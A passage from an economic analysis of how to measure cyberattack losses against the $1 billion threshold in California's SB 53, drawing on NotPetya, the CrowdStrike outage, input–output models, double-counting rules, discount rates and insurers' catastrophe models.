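A cyberattack can also raise a company's borrowing costs. Kamiya and colleagues compared companies that had lost financial information with similar companies that had not, over three years before and after the attack. The victims' credit ratings fell by about a third of a notch on average, and were down three-quarters of a notch two years after the attack. Their sales growth was also 3.2 percentage points lower, though the statistical evidence for that is weaker. A lower rating usually means a higher interest rate, but the extra interest may be modest. If a company with $10 billion of debt had to pay an extra 0.2 percentage points on all of it, the cost would be $20 million a year.

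Maréchal and colleagues summarise mixed results from research on American local governments. In one study, local governments had to offer higher interest on their bonds when the press covered more cyberattacks in their area. Another found that bond yields did not change in the first 30 days after an attack, then fell gradually over the next two years, perhaps because the victims had spent more on IT.

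### Whether to count it

Lost trust reduces a company's income, just as an outage does. A dollar threshold that excluded this loss would be least sensitive to attacks that steal customers' data but leave machines working.

The strongest objection is that share prices are too volatile to decide whether one incident crossed a legal line. They also respond to publicity. Dewan and Ali found that share prices fell by an average of 0.41% when widely read or influential media reported an attack, and by an insignificant 0.05% when only minor outlets did. Widely reported attacks may well be worse, but some of the difference probably comes from the coverage itself. Short sellers, who profit when a price falls, could push it down further, and Block notes that the pattern among small companies might attract them. A company can also affect the measurement by announcing a breach alongside good financial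 results.

Customer records are harder to manipulate and reflect lost income more closely, but they take months to accumulate, so they suit a later assessment better than an incident report. The fact that a rival gains the lost sales is a weaker reason to exclude them, since SB 53 doesn't subtract a thief's gain from the victim's loss.

The evidence therefore supports counting the profit lost from customers who demonstrably left, over a fixed period such as a year, and using the share price only as a rough check. Most of the customer studies found a recovery within a few months, so assuming that customers never return would usually overstate the loss.

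### Loss of trust in a whole system

When people stop trusting one bank, they can move their money to another. If they stop trusting banks or electronic payments in general, no rival gains what the victims lose. People who withdraw deposits as cash can force banks to sell assets at low prices and lend less. People who stop using cards either pay in a less convenient way or don't buy.

There is some evidence that distrust spreads beyond the victim. Kamiya and colleagues found that the shares of other companies in the same industry fell by an average of 0.37% over three days and 0.92% over 11 days. They fell further when the victim was a financial company that had lost financial information. But investors may have expected these companies to spend more on security or suffer attacks, rather than lose customers' trust. The Indian study gives more direct evidence, because customers switched from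 digital payments to cash, though the effect was small and brief.

An event study would be a poor way to measure a collapse of trust across the economy. It subtracts the movement of the whole market, so if an attack on the payment system lowers every share price by 5%, most of the damage disappears from the abnormal returns. An assessor would instead have to compare total payments, deposits and lending with a forecast of what they would have been without the attack.

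The loss is the extra cost of paying another way plus the profit and wages lost on purchases never made, not the whole fall in card payments. Suppose people normally spend $2 billion a day by card, and for 20 days they avoid using cards for 5% of that spending, or $2 billion in all. If they pay for $1.5 billion of those purchases in cash, at an extra cost of 1%, that costs $15 million. If they never make the other $500 million of purchases, and businesses and workers lose 40% of that amount in profit and wages, that costs another $200 million. The total is $215 million, about a tenth of the fall in card payments. A longer panic that stopped banks lending could cost far more.

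SB 53's wording would make even a large loss of public trust in banking difficult to count. Unlike a bank's goodwill, that trust belongs to nobody, so a regulator would have to trace the damage to particular property, such as assets that a bank had to sell at a loss.

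## Losses passed on to customers, suppliers and users of shared technology

A cyberattack can cost other organisations money through supply chains or shared technology. When an attack closes a parts maker, the factories that buy its parts lose production and the steelworks that supplies it loses orders, although their own computers still work. When a program or cloud service that thousands of organisations use fails, they all lose the use of their own systems at once. Welburn and Strong (2021), in *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts*, call the first a cascading failure and the second a common-cause failure, but both cause cascading losses.

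Losses from shared technology are easier to measure than losses passed through a supply chain. An assessor can ask each user of the technology what the failure cost and add up the answers, whereas a customer's profit might have fallen that year even without the disruption to its supplier. Shared technology can also do more damage, because its failure can disable competitors at the same time. If an attack closes one shipping company, its customers can book with another, but they can't if the same faulty program has stopped every shipping company.

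### NotPetya and the victims' customers

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 harmed both users of shared software and customers of the companies it disrupted. Russian military intelligence hid malicious software in an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. The malware spread through Ukrainian subsidiaries into the global networks of large companies, where it encrypted computers with no working way to decrypt them. It halted operations at the shipping company Maersk and left the drug maker Merck unable to fulfil orders for some vaccines.

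*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) provides the best evidence on how NotPetya affected its victims' customers. It uses company filings and more than 4,500 news articles to identify eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya hit. These companies reported total costs of $1.8 billion, ranging from $15 million at the advertising company WPP to $670 million at Merck. The paper then uses a database of commercial relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those companies.

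They compared each customer with companies of similar size in the same industry and country that did not buy from any of the eight. Suppose two American firms make medical equipment. One ships it with Maersk and the other with Evergreen Marine, which NotPetya did not hit. If both firms' profits were moving in the same way before June 2017 and then diverged, the attack on Maersk is the likely reason:

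effect = change in affected customers' profit − change in similar companies' profit

Relative to the comparison group, the customers' annual operating profit fell by 1.3% of their assets, which is about a quarter of the median company's profit. Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times the costs of the eight companies. Adding the eight companies' own costs gives the ratio of the total loss to the first victims' loss:

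($1.8 billion + $7.3 billion) ÷ $1.8 billion ≈ 5

The study gives good reason to think that customers lost money. The two groups' profits had followed similar trends before the attack, and a customer's own security was unrelated to whether its supplier had an office in Ukraine. The dollar total is much less certain. The standard error of the main estimate implies a 95% range of roughly $0.7 billion to $14 billion for the customers' loss, and a ratio of 1.4 to nearly 9.

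The conversion into dollars is also questionable. Crosignani and colleagues describe their estimate of $7.3 billion as conservative. Applying a 1.3% fall in customers' profits to the paper's averages reproduces that figure. But the regression estimated a fall in profits equal to 1.3% of the customers' assets, which would exceed $100 billion a year for the same companies. That sum is hard to believe, and the most likely explanation is that the regression gives small and large companies equal weight.

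Companies in the comparison group may also have won sales from the affected customers, which would widen the gap between the groups even though those sales were transferred rather than lost. Some companies in the comparison group may have bought from unlisted victims that never disclosed the attack, which would narrow the gap.

The losses were concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers. Those with one to four suppliers in the victim's industry lost profit equal to 2.9% of their assets, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. Crosignani and colleagues also found no significant effect on the customers' own customers or on the victims' suppliers. The suppliers may have kept delivering or sold to someone else. The affected customers avoided cutting jobs or investment by using up cash and borrowing more from their banks at higher interest rates, so the losses might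 have spread further if the attack had come during a credit shortage.

### Where the $10 billion figure came from

News reports usually put the cost of NotPetya at $10 billion. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) traces that figure to a White House estimate that became standard partly because the popular press repeated it, notably Wired in 2018. When the White House publicly blamed Russia for the attack, it referred only to "billions of dollars in damage" (Insurance Journal, 2018).

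The $10 billion is close to the $9.1 billion that the eight companies and their customers lost, but the two totals cover different victims. Crosignani and colleagues left out Ukrainian companies, government agencies and hospitals. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. If that is right, the $1.8 billion lost by eight companies elsewhere was at most a fifth of the first victims' losses:

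$1.8 billion ÷ 0.2 = $9 billion

Adding the customers' $7.3 billion would then bring the total above $16 billion. But ESET could count infected computers much more easily than dollar losses, so its percentage may not apply to those losses. Without a published breakdown of the $10 billion, nobody can tell whether it includes any of the customers' losses.

Johansmeyer still considers it the most credible published figure. The main alternative is a range of $3 billion to $57 billion from Welburn and Strong, who modelled how losses spread from individual firms. Johansmeyer discards both ends as outliers, but the width of the range suggests that the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

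NotPetya passes a $1 billion threshold on all of these totals if lost income counts. If only direct losses count, the eight companies might not reach it. Two of them, the food company Mondelez and the software company Nuance, separated the cost of investigating and restoring their systems from lost sales. That cost was $108 million of their combined $272 million in losses, or 40%. If the other six had the same proportion, the direct losses of all eight would be about $720 million. This estimate relies on data from only two companies, and the losses of victims in Ukraine would add to the total.

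### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 is the clearest recent example of loss through shared technology. *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), by the cloud-outage insurer Parametrix, gives the most quoted estimate of the loss, $5.4 billion. The estimate covers only the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and excludes Microsoft, whose Windows operating system ran on the computers that crashed. Parametrix found that the outage disrupted 124 of the remaining 499 companies.

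The CrowdStrike outage cost each disrupted Fortune 500 company an average of $44 million, with industry averages ranging from $6 million in manufacturing to $143 million for airlines, according to Claims Journal (2024). Health care lost the most in total, at $1.94 billion, followed by banking at $1.15 billion (CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company*). The update disrupted every airline in the Fortune 500, so stranded passengers could not easily switch to a competitor.

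Parametrix calls the $5.4 billion a "direct financial loss". As in Cyentia Institute's data, "direct" here apparently includes lost income. The estimate leaves out smaller American companies, companies based abroad and public bodies. It also leaves out what Parametrix describes as the ripple effect, meaning losses at businesses that rely on the 124 companies, so the figure is too low as a total for the whole economy.

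The estimate may nevertheless be too high for the companies it does cover. Another modelling firm, Cyence, put the economic loss at $1 billion to $3 billion, with a best estimate of $1.7 billion. Johansmeyer prefers Cyence's figure, arguing that in other recent incidents the economic loss was not far above the insured loss. That argument is weaker for very large companies, which often have large deductibles and buy too little cover for a long outage. Parametrix assumed that insurers would pay only 10% to 20% of the total.

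Insurance figures are too imprecise to show which estimate is right. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter expected insured losses of $300 million to $1 billion, according to Fortune (2024). If insurers paid 10% to 20% of the economic loss, that loss could have been $1.5 billion to $10 billion, a range that includes both estimates.

### How an input–output model works

Crosignani and colleagues had to wait for two years of company accounts. An assessor who needs an estimate sooner can use national statistics in an input–output model, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed to describe how industries buy from one another. The table shows the cost of everything that goes into $1 of each sector's output in a two-sector economy.

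| | $1 of manufacturing | $1 of services |
|---|---|---|
| Bought from manufacturing | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| Bought from services | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| Value added (wages, profit and similar income) | $0.70 | $0.60 |

The top two rows form a matrix, A = [[0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.1]]. Now suppose final demand for manufactured goods, meaning purchases by households and other final buyers, falls by $300 million. Manufacturers cut output by $300 million, so they buy $30 million less from one another and $60 million less from services. The service companies then buy $18 million less from manufacturers and $6 million less from one another, and so on in ever smaller rounds. Leontief's formula adds up all the rounds at once:

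x = (I − A)⁻¹f

Here f is the fall in final demand for each sector, x is the resulting fall in output, and I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1 in matrix arithmetic. For this economy:

(I − A)⁻¹ = [[1.2, 0.4], [0.267, 1.2]]

Multiplying the first column by $300 million gives the fall in each sector's gross output, which is the value of everything it sells. Multiplying that fall by the sector's value added per dollar of output gives the income lost.

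| | Fall in gross output | Value added per $1 | Fall in value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | $360 million | $0.70 | $252 million |
| Services | $80 million | $0.60 | $48 million |
| Total | $440 million | | $300 million |

Companies lost $440 million of sales, but the economy lost only $300 million of income. The other $140 million is goods and services that companies would have sold to one another. When a manufacturer doesn't buy $60 million of services, the service companies lose $60 million of sales. That $60 million is also part of the price of the goods the manufacturer failed to sell, so adding up every company's lost sales counts it twice.

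If no inputs are imported, the fall in value added equals the original fall in final demand, whatever numbers are in the matrix. This is because the price of a finished product is the sum of the wages, profits and other income earned in making it. A "multiplier" of 1.47 ($440 million ÷ $300 million) therefore measures how many times money would have changed hands, and the total income lost is still $300 million.

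Whether losses are measured as sales or as value added can decide whether an incident passes a threshold. If final demand falls by $800 million in the same economy, lost sales come to $1.17 billion and lost value added to $800 million. A regulator who added up the lost revenue of every affected company would conclude that the incident had passed a $1 billion threshold.

A more basic problem with applying Leontief's formula to cyberattacks is that it starts with a fall in demand, which passes backwards from a company to its suppliers, whereas a cyberattack usually starts with a fall in supply, which passes forwards to customers. Crosignani and colleagues found large losses from NotPetya among customers of the affected companies but none they could measure among suppliers, the reverse of what the formula would predict. Suppliers sometimes suffer too, as after the 2025 attack on the carmaker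 Jaguar Land Rover, but a model that counts only their losses will miss much of the damage.

### What the simple model leaves out

Leontief's model assumes that every company needs its inputs in fixed proportions, cannot replace one with another and adjusts at once. Suppose an attack closes a maker of car door locks for ten days, costing it $5 million in sales. The car plant that buys the locks adds $15 million of value a day and has four days of locks in stock, so it closes for six days and loses $90 million, 18 times the lock maker's lost sales. Treating the attack as a $5 million fall in demand for locks would miss the plant's loss completely.

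Small changes to the example would greatly change the $90 million loss. If the plant had ten days of locks in stock, or could buy the same lock elsewhere, it would lose almost nothing. If it later made half the missing cars in overtime, it would lose $45 million plus the extra wages. Companies hit by NotPetya made both kinds of adjustment. The skincare company Beiersdorf reported that €35 million of sales had moved from the second quarter to the third, and Maersk's staff handled about 80% of its normal volume by hand.

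| What the simple model omits | Effect on its estimate | Models that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories | Too high | Adaptive models |
| Substitution of other suppliers or inputs | Too high | Equilibrium models; partly, adaptive models that allow for imports |
| Catching up after the interruption | Too high | Adaptive models |
| Bottlenecks | Too low | Adaptive models |
| Slow recovery | Too low if the model covers too short a period | Dynamic inoperability models; adaptive models |

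Zhu, Avraam and Baker (2024), in *Macroeconomic models for predicting indirect impacts of disasters*, explain how the more elaborate models differ. An inoperability model expresses Leontief's formula in percentages. A sector's inoperability is the share of its normal output it fails to produce, from 0 for normal operation to 1 for a complete shutdown. If manufacturing in the two-sector example normally produces $3.6 billion and services $1.6 billion over the same period, their inoperability is 10% and 5%. Percentages suit cyberattacks because an investigator may know that 40% of hospitals are offline before anyone knows the cost. However, the basic version keeps all of Leontief's assumptions and gives the same answer in dollars.

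The dynamic version adds time. In each period, a sector's inoperability moves part of the way towards the level that current demand and the state of other sectors would imply:

q(t+1) = q(t) + K[A\*q(t) + d(t) − q(t)]

Here q is inoperability, d is the disruption to demand as a share of normal output, A\* is the matrix A converted to percentages, and K sets how fast each sector adjusts. The total loss depends heavily on K. A sector that normally produces $100 million a day and starts 40% offline loses about $290 million of output if the shortfall halves every five days, and about $580 million if it halves every ten days.

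Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* reports the results of applying this model to six hypothetical attacks and failures in the United States. The estimated loss from an attack on hospitals ranged from $6.2 billion to $62.1 billion, depending mainly on how quickly the hospitals recovered. The estimated loss from the failure of a major cloud provider ranged from $540 million to $1.26 billion, so the assumptions alone determined whether the estimate passed $1 billion.

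The adaptive regional input–output model goes further by representing limits on supply. In *An adaptive regional input-output model*, Hallegatte (2008) used it to simulate Louisiana's economy after Hurricane Katrina. At each step, the model adds up the orders each sector has received, including orders for rebuilding, and then works out how much the sector can produce:

production = the smallest of demand, capacity and what the scarcest input allows

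Capacity falls when a disaster destroys equipment, but can rise above normal for a while as companies work overtime. If a sector cannot fill all its orders, it fills part of each one. Companies then order more to rebuild their stocks, and the calculation repeats until production returns to normal.

Hallegatte's later *Modeling the Role of Inventories and Heterogeneity* adds stocks of inputs and separates supplies that companies can store from those they cannot, such as electricity and water. A shortage of a supply that companies cannot store can stop the whole economy at once. Cloud computing and card payments probably belong with electricity and water, since a business cannot stockpile them for use during an outage.

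An adaptive model needs many more assumptions, including how much stock each sector holds and how much overtime it can work. Hallegatte found that the results depended most on how far the construction industry could exceed its normal output and how long it took to reach that level. Construction hardly matters after a cyberattack, which destroys few buildings. The equivalent might be the number of technicians available to restore computers, but there is little evidence to estimate it with.

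Even the adaptive input–output model keeps inputs in fixed proportions, whereas equilibrium models let companies and households switch to other products as prices change. Zhu and colleagues note that equilibrium models tend to give optimistic results because they assume everyone adapts well. Few companies can change suppliers in the first week of an outage, so input–output models are better suited to short interruptions and equilibrium models to long ones.

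### The ratio of total to direct loss

Published ratios of total to direct loss differ, partly because researchers use "direct" to mean different things. The ratios differ too much for a counting rule to replace this modelling by multiplying the first victims' losses by a fixed number.

| Event | What counts as the direct loss | Total ÷ direct |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 (inoperability model) | Losses in the sectors first disrupted | About 2.0 |
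| North American blackout of 2003 (inoperability model) | Losses in the sectors first disrupted | About 2.2 |
| A 10% fall in demand for air travel (inoperability model) | Losses in air transport | 2.5 to 3.6 |
| Hurricane with direct losses above $200 billion (Hallegatte's adaptive model) | Mostly destroyed property | About 2 |
| NotPetya (Crosignani and colleagues) | Costs reported by eight companies, including lost sales | About 5, with a range of 1.4 to 9 |

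The evidence supports a ratio between roughly 1 and 5 for most incidents. It should be near 1 when customers have plenty of other suppliers, like those that escaped measurable losses after NotPetya, and near 5 when the victims supply things that customers cannot quickly replace. Higher ratios are possible when the victim is a single bottleneck, such as the maker of door locks. The modelled ratios around 2 should be treated with some caution, because demand-driven models can miss losses to customers and often report lost output instead of lost income. The ratio of 5 was measured at real companies, but it comes from one attack and has a wide margin of error.

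In Hallegatte's model, the ratio of total loss to first loss also rises with the size of the event, because a larger disaster can exhaust stocks and spare capacity. Leontief's model keeps the ratio constant. If Hallegatte's model is right, a multiplier taken from ordinary outages would understate the losses from a catastrophe. The ratio is of little use for shared technology, because every user of the failed product suffers a first loss. For example, multiplying Parametrix's figure of $5.4 billion for the CrowdStrike outage by 5 would give $27 billion, but there is no evidence for a loss of that size.

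Choosing a multiplier would in effect change the threshold. An attack would pass $1 billion once the first victims had lost $500 million with a multiplier of 2, or $200 million with a multiplier of 5. An estimate is easier to defend if the assessor lists the victims' largest customers and finds out how much stock each one held, whether it could buy elsewhere and how much of its lost production it later made up.

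## Adding the losses without counting any twice

An assessor who has measured every loss from a cyberattack still has to decide whose losses to include, whether other people's gains reduce the total, how long to keep counting and how much a loss five years away is worth today. The assessor can also easily count the same loss twice, for example by adding a company's lost future profits to the fall in its share price.

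An invented attack, with invented figures here and below, shows how much these choices matter. Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into a company that supplies ordering software to thousands of businesses. The model steals money from the company's accounts and disables the software for two weeks. The businesses that use the software lose sales, and so do the companies that sell them goods, which the table calls second-tier suppliers.

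| Loss | Amount ($ million, invented) | Gain or recovery that offsets it |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the supplier's systems | 120 | None |
| Money stolen from the supplier | 80 | The thieves gain 80 |
| Supplier's lost profit during the outage | 150 | None |
| Customers' lost profit | 900 | Customers recover, or rivals gain, 350 |
| Second-tier suppliers' lost profit | 250 | None |
| Supplier's future profit lost through distrust | 200 | Rivals gain 160 |
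| Supplier's legal costs and fines | 100 | The government receives 40 in fines |
| Fall in the value of the supplier's shares | 1,100 | None, but it overlaps with other losses |

The business losses in the table are lost profit, not lost sales, which would overlap.

### Gross and net losses

A gross total adds up what each victim lost. A net total subtracts what other people gained because of the attack, so it estimates how much poorer the attack left society. It is often unclear which kind a published total is. Hallegatte and Przyluski, in *The economics of natural disasters*, observe that the media, insurers and international institutions often report different costs for the same disaster, partly because disasters redistribute so much money that it is hard to tell what an estimate includes.

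Suppose one of the customers is a hotel chain that cannot take bookings. If its guests book with another chain, that chain's gain offsets most of the loss, but if the other hotels are full, there is no gain to offset it. The size of the offset therefore depends on spare capacity. Hallegatte, in *The Indirect Cost of Natural Disasters*, notes that indirect losses can even be negative when there are enough idle resources to cope.

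Unlike sales that rivals win, sales that a company recovers later reduce its own loss. If customers recover $200 million of the $350 million and rivals gain the other $150 million, the customers' own loss is $700 million. Even a gross total should arguably leave out the recovered $200 million once the assessor can see it in the accounts.

Fines are a transfer from the supplier to the government, so a net total leaves them out. Lawyers and technicians are also paid because of the attack, but a net total counts their fees because society loses the value of the other work they could have done in that time. *The economic and social costs of crime* (Brand and Price, 2000), a study for Britain's Home Office, applies this idea of opportunity cost throughout.

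A net total also depends on which countries the assessor includes. If all the losses are American but the rivals that gain $160 million from distrust are European, a count for the United States alone would not subtract that gain. Cybercrime is hard to assign to a single country. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Anderson, Barton and colleagues ask whether the theft of secrets from the defence company BAE would be a British crime, because its main stock-market listing is in Britain, or an American one, because it does more business in the United States. They chose to work mainly from global figures. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not specify where the damaged property must be, which favours a worldwide count.

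Companies that escaped the attack may spend more on security because of it. Anderson, Barton and colleagues include such defence costs in the cost of cybercrime to society, and they can far exceed what the criminals earn. The network of hijacked computers behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion preventing spam. But defence costs are often difficult to assign even to one type of crime, let alone to the single incident that SB 53 requires.

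### Whether stolen money is a loss to society

Many economists would subtract the thieves' $80 million as well. Tullock (1971), in *The Cost of Transfers*, noted that earlier discussions had treated transfers as essentially costless to society, and looked for the cost in the resources people spend on obtaining or preventing them. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, made the same point about theft. The thief's gain offsets the victim's loss, but thieves spend time stealing, and everyone else spends money on protection. Goods may also be worth less to the thief than to the owner, or be damaged during the theft. Usher (1987), in *Theft as a Paradigm for Departures from Efficiency*, excluded the sum stolen from the social cost of theft, and divided that cost into the thief's labour, the victim's defensive labour, the destruction of goods and deadweight loss (the value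 of activity that people give up because of theft).

Government studies of crime often count stolen property as a loss, even though the thief gains it. Brand and Price distinguish between wanted and unwanted transfers, and treat theft as a cost because the victim did not agree to it and the property leaves the legal economy. The Home Office still uses this approach. *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020* (Haslam, Acres and colleagues, 2026) counts the full value of stolen property, without subtracting what victims later get back. *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* (Cornwell and Watkins, 2026) puts the cost of fraud in England and Wales at £14.4 billion, including £3.2 billion that fraudsters took from individuals. Anderson, Barton and colleagues likewise count money taken from victims' accounts and do not deduct what the criminals earn.

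Including transfers to criminals can change a total considerably. In *The Aggregate Cost of Crime in the United States* (2021), the economist David Anderson estimated the annual cost at $4.71 trillion to $5.76 trillion with transfers and $2.86 trillion to $3.92 trillion without them. There is no professional standard for deciding whether to include them. For *Cost of Crime to the United States* (2017), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed experts. Of the 16 who gave an opinion, 14 said there was no commonly used way to estimate the cost of crime.

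Counting theft as a loss seems the better choice for a severity threshold. If an AI agent took $5 billion from pension accounts and caused no other damage, a total that treated theft as a transfer rather than a loss might include little more than the cost of the investigation. That would be odd under a law that names theft as one way to cause a catastrophe.

Counting theft while subtracting rivals' gains needs a justification. The victim's lack of consent is not enough, because the software supplier did not want to lose its customers to a rival or pay a fine either. Brand and Price's other criterion, whether the money stays in the legal economy, works better. A rival's profit and a fine paid to a government both stay in it, whereas stolen money leaves, at least until the thief spends it.

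### The same loss under two names

An asset is valuable largely because of the income it will produce, so an assessor who adds the value of a lost asset to the income it would have earned counts one loss twice. A UN Statistics Division paper on economic loss explains that direct losses appear in national accounts as changes in stocks of assets, while statisticians must estimate indirect losses from flows such as production. Direct and indirect losses overlap when the stock and the flow measure the same loss.

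Suppose an attacker destroys a database that nobody can rebuild, and a buyer would have paid $60 million for it because of the profit it was going to earn. An assessor can count the $60 million or the lost future profit, but not both. If the company can rebuild the database, the cost of rebuilding it and the profit lost in the meantime are separate losses, so the supplier's $120 million for restoration and its $150 million of lost profit can both go into the total. Goodwill is like the database that nobody can rebuild. The $200 million of future profit lost through distrust already estimates the lost goodwill, so also adding an accountant's write-down of goodwill would count the same loss twice.

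The fall in share value causes the largest overlap. A share price reflects expected profits, so the $1.1 billion fall should already include every cost that the supplier bears:

120 + 80 + 150 + 200 + 100 = 650

The other $450 million may not be a separate loss. If investors expect customers to sue for compensation, part of it is already counted in the customers' $900 million. Investors may also have overreacted, or learned that the supplier's security had always been poor. An assessor could use the fall in share price instead of the list of costs, which would give $1.1 billion for the supplier alone and $2.25 billion including the losses of its customers and second-tier suppliers. That avoids counting the supplier's costs twice but may still count some of the customers' losses twice. SB 53 prevents this overlap by excluding lost equity value.

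Compensation and insurance move a loss from one party to another. If the supplier's insurer pays it $100 million, the supplier's loss falls from $650 million to $550 million, the insurer loses $100 million, and their combined loss stays at $650 million. Haslam and colleagues therefore leave out insurance payouts and count only the cost of running the insurance, such as staff and offices. Cornwell and Watkins leave out banks' refunds to fraud victims for the same reason. Anderson, Barton and colleagues class compensation and fines as direct costs of cybercrime. That is reasonable when measuring what a bank pays, but if the total already includes the customers' losses, adding the bank's compensation counts those losses twice.

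### The period and the discount rate

Losses can appear within days or take years. Haslam and colleagues assume that victims lose property within a year of a crime, that lost output can continue for up to five years, and that some criminal-justice costs, mainly imprisonment for homicide, last for up to 20 years. SB 53 doesn't set a period over which losses count.

Counting losses over a short period can make the total too high as well as too low. Suppose an assessor stops counting losses from the invented attack when the software starts working again, by which time the supplier has paid for the restoration. The total is $1.5 billion, which leaves out $300 million in losses from distrust and legal bills over the next few years. But over those years customers also recover sales and rivals' gains become visible, so the net loss is $1.25 billion. Similarly, after NotPetya, anyone who stopped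 counting at the end of June 2017 would have mistaken Beiersdorf's delayed sales for lost ones.

Discounting reduces later losses, because a dollar today can earn a return before the later loss arrives. At an annual discount rate r, a loss that occurs in t years has a present value of:

present value = loss ÷ (1 + r)^t

According to American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*, the US government's long-standing guidance for analysing regulations specified discount rates of 3%, to represent how society values the present over the future, and 7%, the average pre-tax return on private capital. A revision in November 2023 replaced these with 2%, according to Columbia Law School's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a return to the earlier guidance.

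The table applies these rates to the $200 million lost through distrust, assumed to occur in five equal yearly amounts, and to a separate invented loss of $1.25 billion that occurs all at once after ten years.

| Discount rate | $40 million a year for five years | $1.25 billion after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $1.25 billion |
| 2% | $189 million | $1.03 billion |
| 3% | $183 million | $930 million |
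| 7% | $164 million | $635 million |

The discount rate determines whether the ten-year loss passes $1 billion, but few losses from a cyberattack take that long to appear. For the loss from distrust, the length of the period counted matters much more than the rate. Even a 7% rate removes only $36 million, while a rule that stopped counting after one year would remove $160 million.

### Five totals for one attack

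The next table shows five ways of adding up the losses from the invented attack, without discounting. It compares each total with the thresholds in California's vetoed SB 1047 ("at least $500 million") and in SB 53 ("more than $1 billion"), leaving aside which losses each text covers.

| What the total includes | Calculation ($ million, invented) | Total | At least $500 million? | More than $1 billion? |
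|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed and stolen property only | 120 + 80 | 200 | No | No |
| The supplier's own costs | 120 + 80 + 150 + 200 + 100 | 650 | Yes | No |
| Everyone's gross losses | 650 + 900 + 250 | 1,800 | Yes | Yes |
| Net loss to society, with theft counted | 1,800 − 350 − 160 − 40 | 1,250 | Yes | Yes |
| Gross losses plus the fall in share value | 1,800 + 1,100 | 2,900 | Yes | Yes |

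The largest total is more than 14 times the smallest. Only the $2.9 billion total is wrong, because it counts some losses twice. The other four are correct but measure different things. The double counting doesn't change the result here, since gross losses alone pass both thresholds, but it would in a smaller attack. If every figure were 40% as large, gross losses would be $720 million, and adding the fall in share value would bring the total to $1.16 billion.

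The net total is sensitive to how much the customers' losses shrink afterwards. If they recover, or rivals gain, $600 million instead of $350 million, the calculation becomes:

1,800 − 600 − 160 − 40 = 1,000

A loss of exactly $1 billion does not exceed SB 53's threshold, although it would have met the "at least $1 billion" threshold in New York's original RAISE Act. The treatment of theft can also determine whether a loss near $1 billion crosses the threshold. With an offset of $550 million, the net loss is $1.05 billion if the stolen money counts and $970 million if it is excluded as a transfer.

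The calculation also assumes that second-tier suppliers recover nothing. That is plausible for a company selling fresh food, which spoils, but less so for one selling cardboard boxes, because a customer catching up on its own orders will still need the boxes. If second-tier suppliers recovered two-thirds of their losses, as the customers do in the $600 million case, the net total would fall by another $167 million, to $833 million. An assessor who subtracts recovered sales at one level of the supply chain therefore has to look for them at the other levels too, using the accounts of companies that may have no direct dealings with the software supplier.

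## Estimating the chance of passing the threshold before anything happens

A developer assessing an AI model before release has no losses to add up, so it has to estimate how likely the model is to contribute to an incident costing more than $1 billion. Very few past cyberattacks have cost that much. Property insurers had a similar problem with hurricanes when they estimated future losses from past claims alone. When Hurricane Andrew reached Florida in 1992, firms that simulated storms on computers projected insured losses of up to $13 billion, but insurers who relied on past claims did not believe them. Insured losses reached $15.5 billion and several insurers became insolvent, according to NAIC's *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024), a draft guide from the association of American state insurance regulators. Insurers now use these simulations, called catastrophe models, for cyberattacks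 too.

### How a catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model simulates many possible events and calculates what each would cost. NAIC describes four modules for natural disasters, and each has a rough equivalent for cyberattacks.

| Module | Hurricane | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Possible storms, the yearly chance of each and the wind speed at each address | Possible attacks and outages, the yearly chance of each and how long each company is offline |
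| Exposure | Buildings, their construction and their insured value | Companies, their income and the technology they depend on |
| Vulnerability | Damage at a given wind speed, and income lost during repairs | Cost of restoring systems, and income lost while they are down |
| Financial | What insurers pay | What insurers pay |

Suppose the hazard module contains a three-day outage at a cloud provider, with a 1% chance in any year. The exposure module records that an online shop uses this provider, makes $10 million of profit a day and has an insurance policy with a $5 million deductible and a $20 million limit. The vulnerability module estimates the shop's loss at $32 million, including $30 million in lost profit and $2 million in restoration costs. The financial module subtracts the deductible and applies the limit, so the insurer pays $20 million. The model repeats this for every company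 in the insurer's portfolio and adds up the results.

Indirect loss enters the calculation in the vulnerability module, where the shop's lost profit is by far the largest item. Lost income is also by far the largest item in some real models. In 2019, Insurance Journal reported that business interruption made up 94.4% of insured costs in a modelled loss of data across a leading operating system, and 92% in a modelled long outage at a major cloud provider. A counting rule that excluded lost income would remove more than nine-tenths of either total.

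Other indirect losses never enter the model. The shop bears the $12 million that its insurer doesn't pay, but the insured loss excludes it. The model also omits a supplier's lost sales if the supplier has no insurance or its policy doesn't cover interruptions at its customers, and it omits most reputational loss. An AI developer that used an insurer's model would therefore have to use the loss calculated before the financial module reduces it, and extend the exposure module to companies the insurer doesn't cover.

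### From a list of events to a probability

The next table is a catalogue of five invented events, with three loss totals for each, depending on which losses the assessor counts.

| Event (invented) | Chance in a year | Insured loss | First victims' loss | Everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage at a payroll company | 10% | $40 million | $100 million | $150 million |
| Ransomware at a hospital chain | 4% | $150 million | $400 million | $1.2 billion |
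| Faulty update to security software | 2% | $300 million | $900 million | $1.5 billion |
| Long outage at a cloud provider | 1% | $900 million | $3 billion | $9 billion |
| Malware that spreads by itself | 0.5% | $1.5 billion | $8 billion | $32 billion |

The average annual loss is the sum of every event's loss multiplied by its yearly chance. For the first victims, this is:

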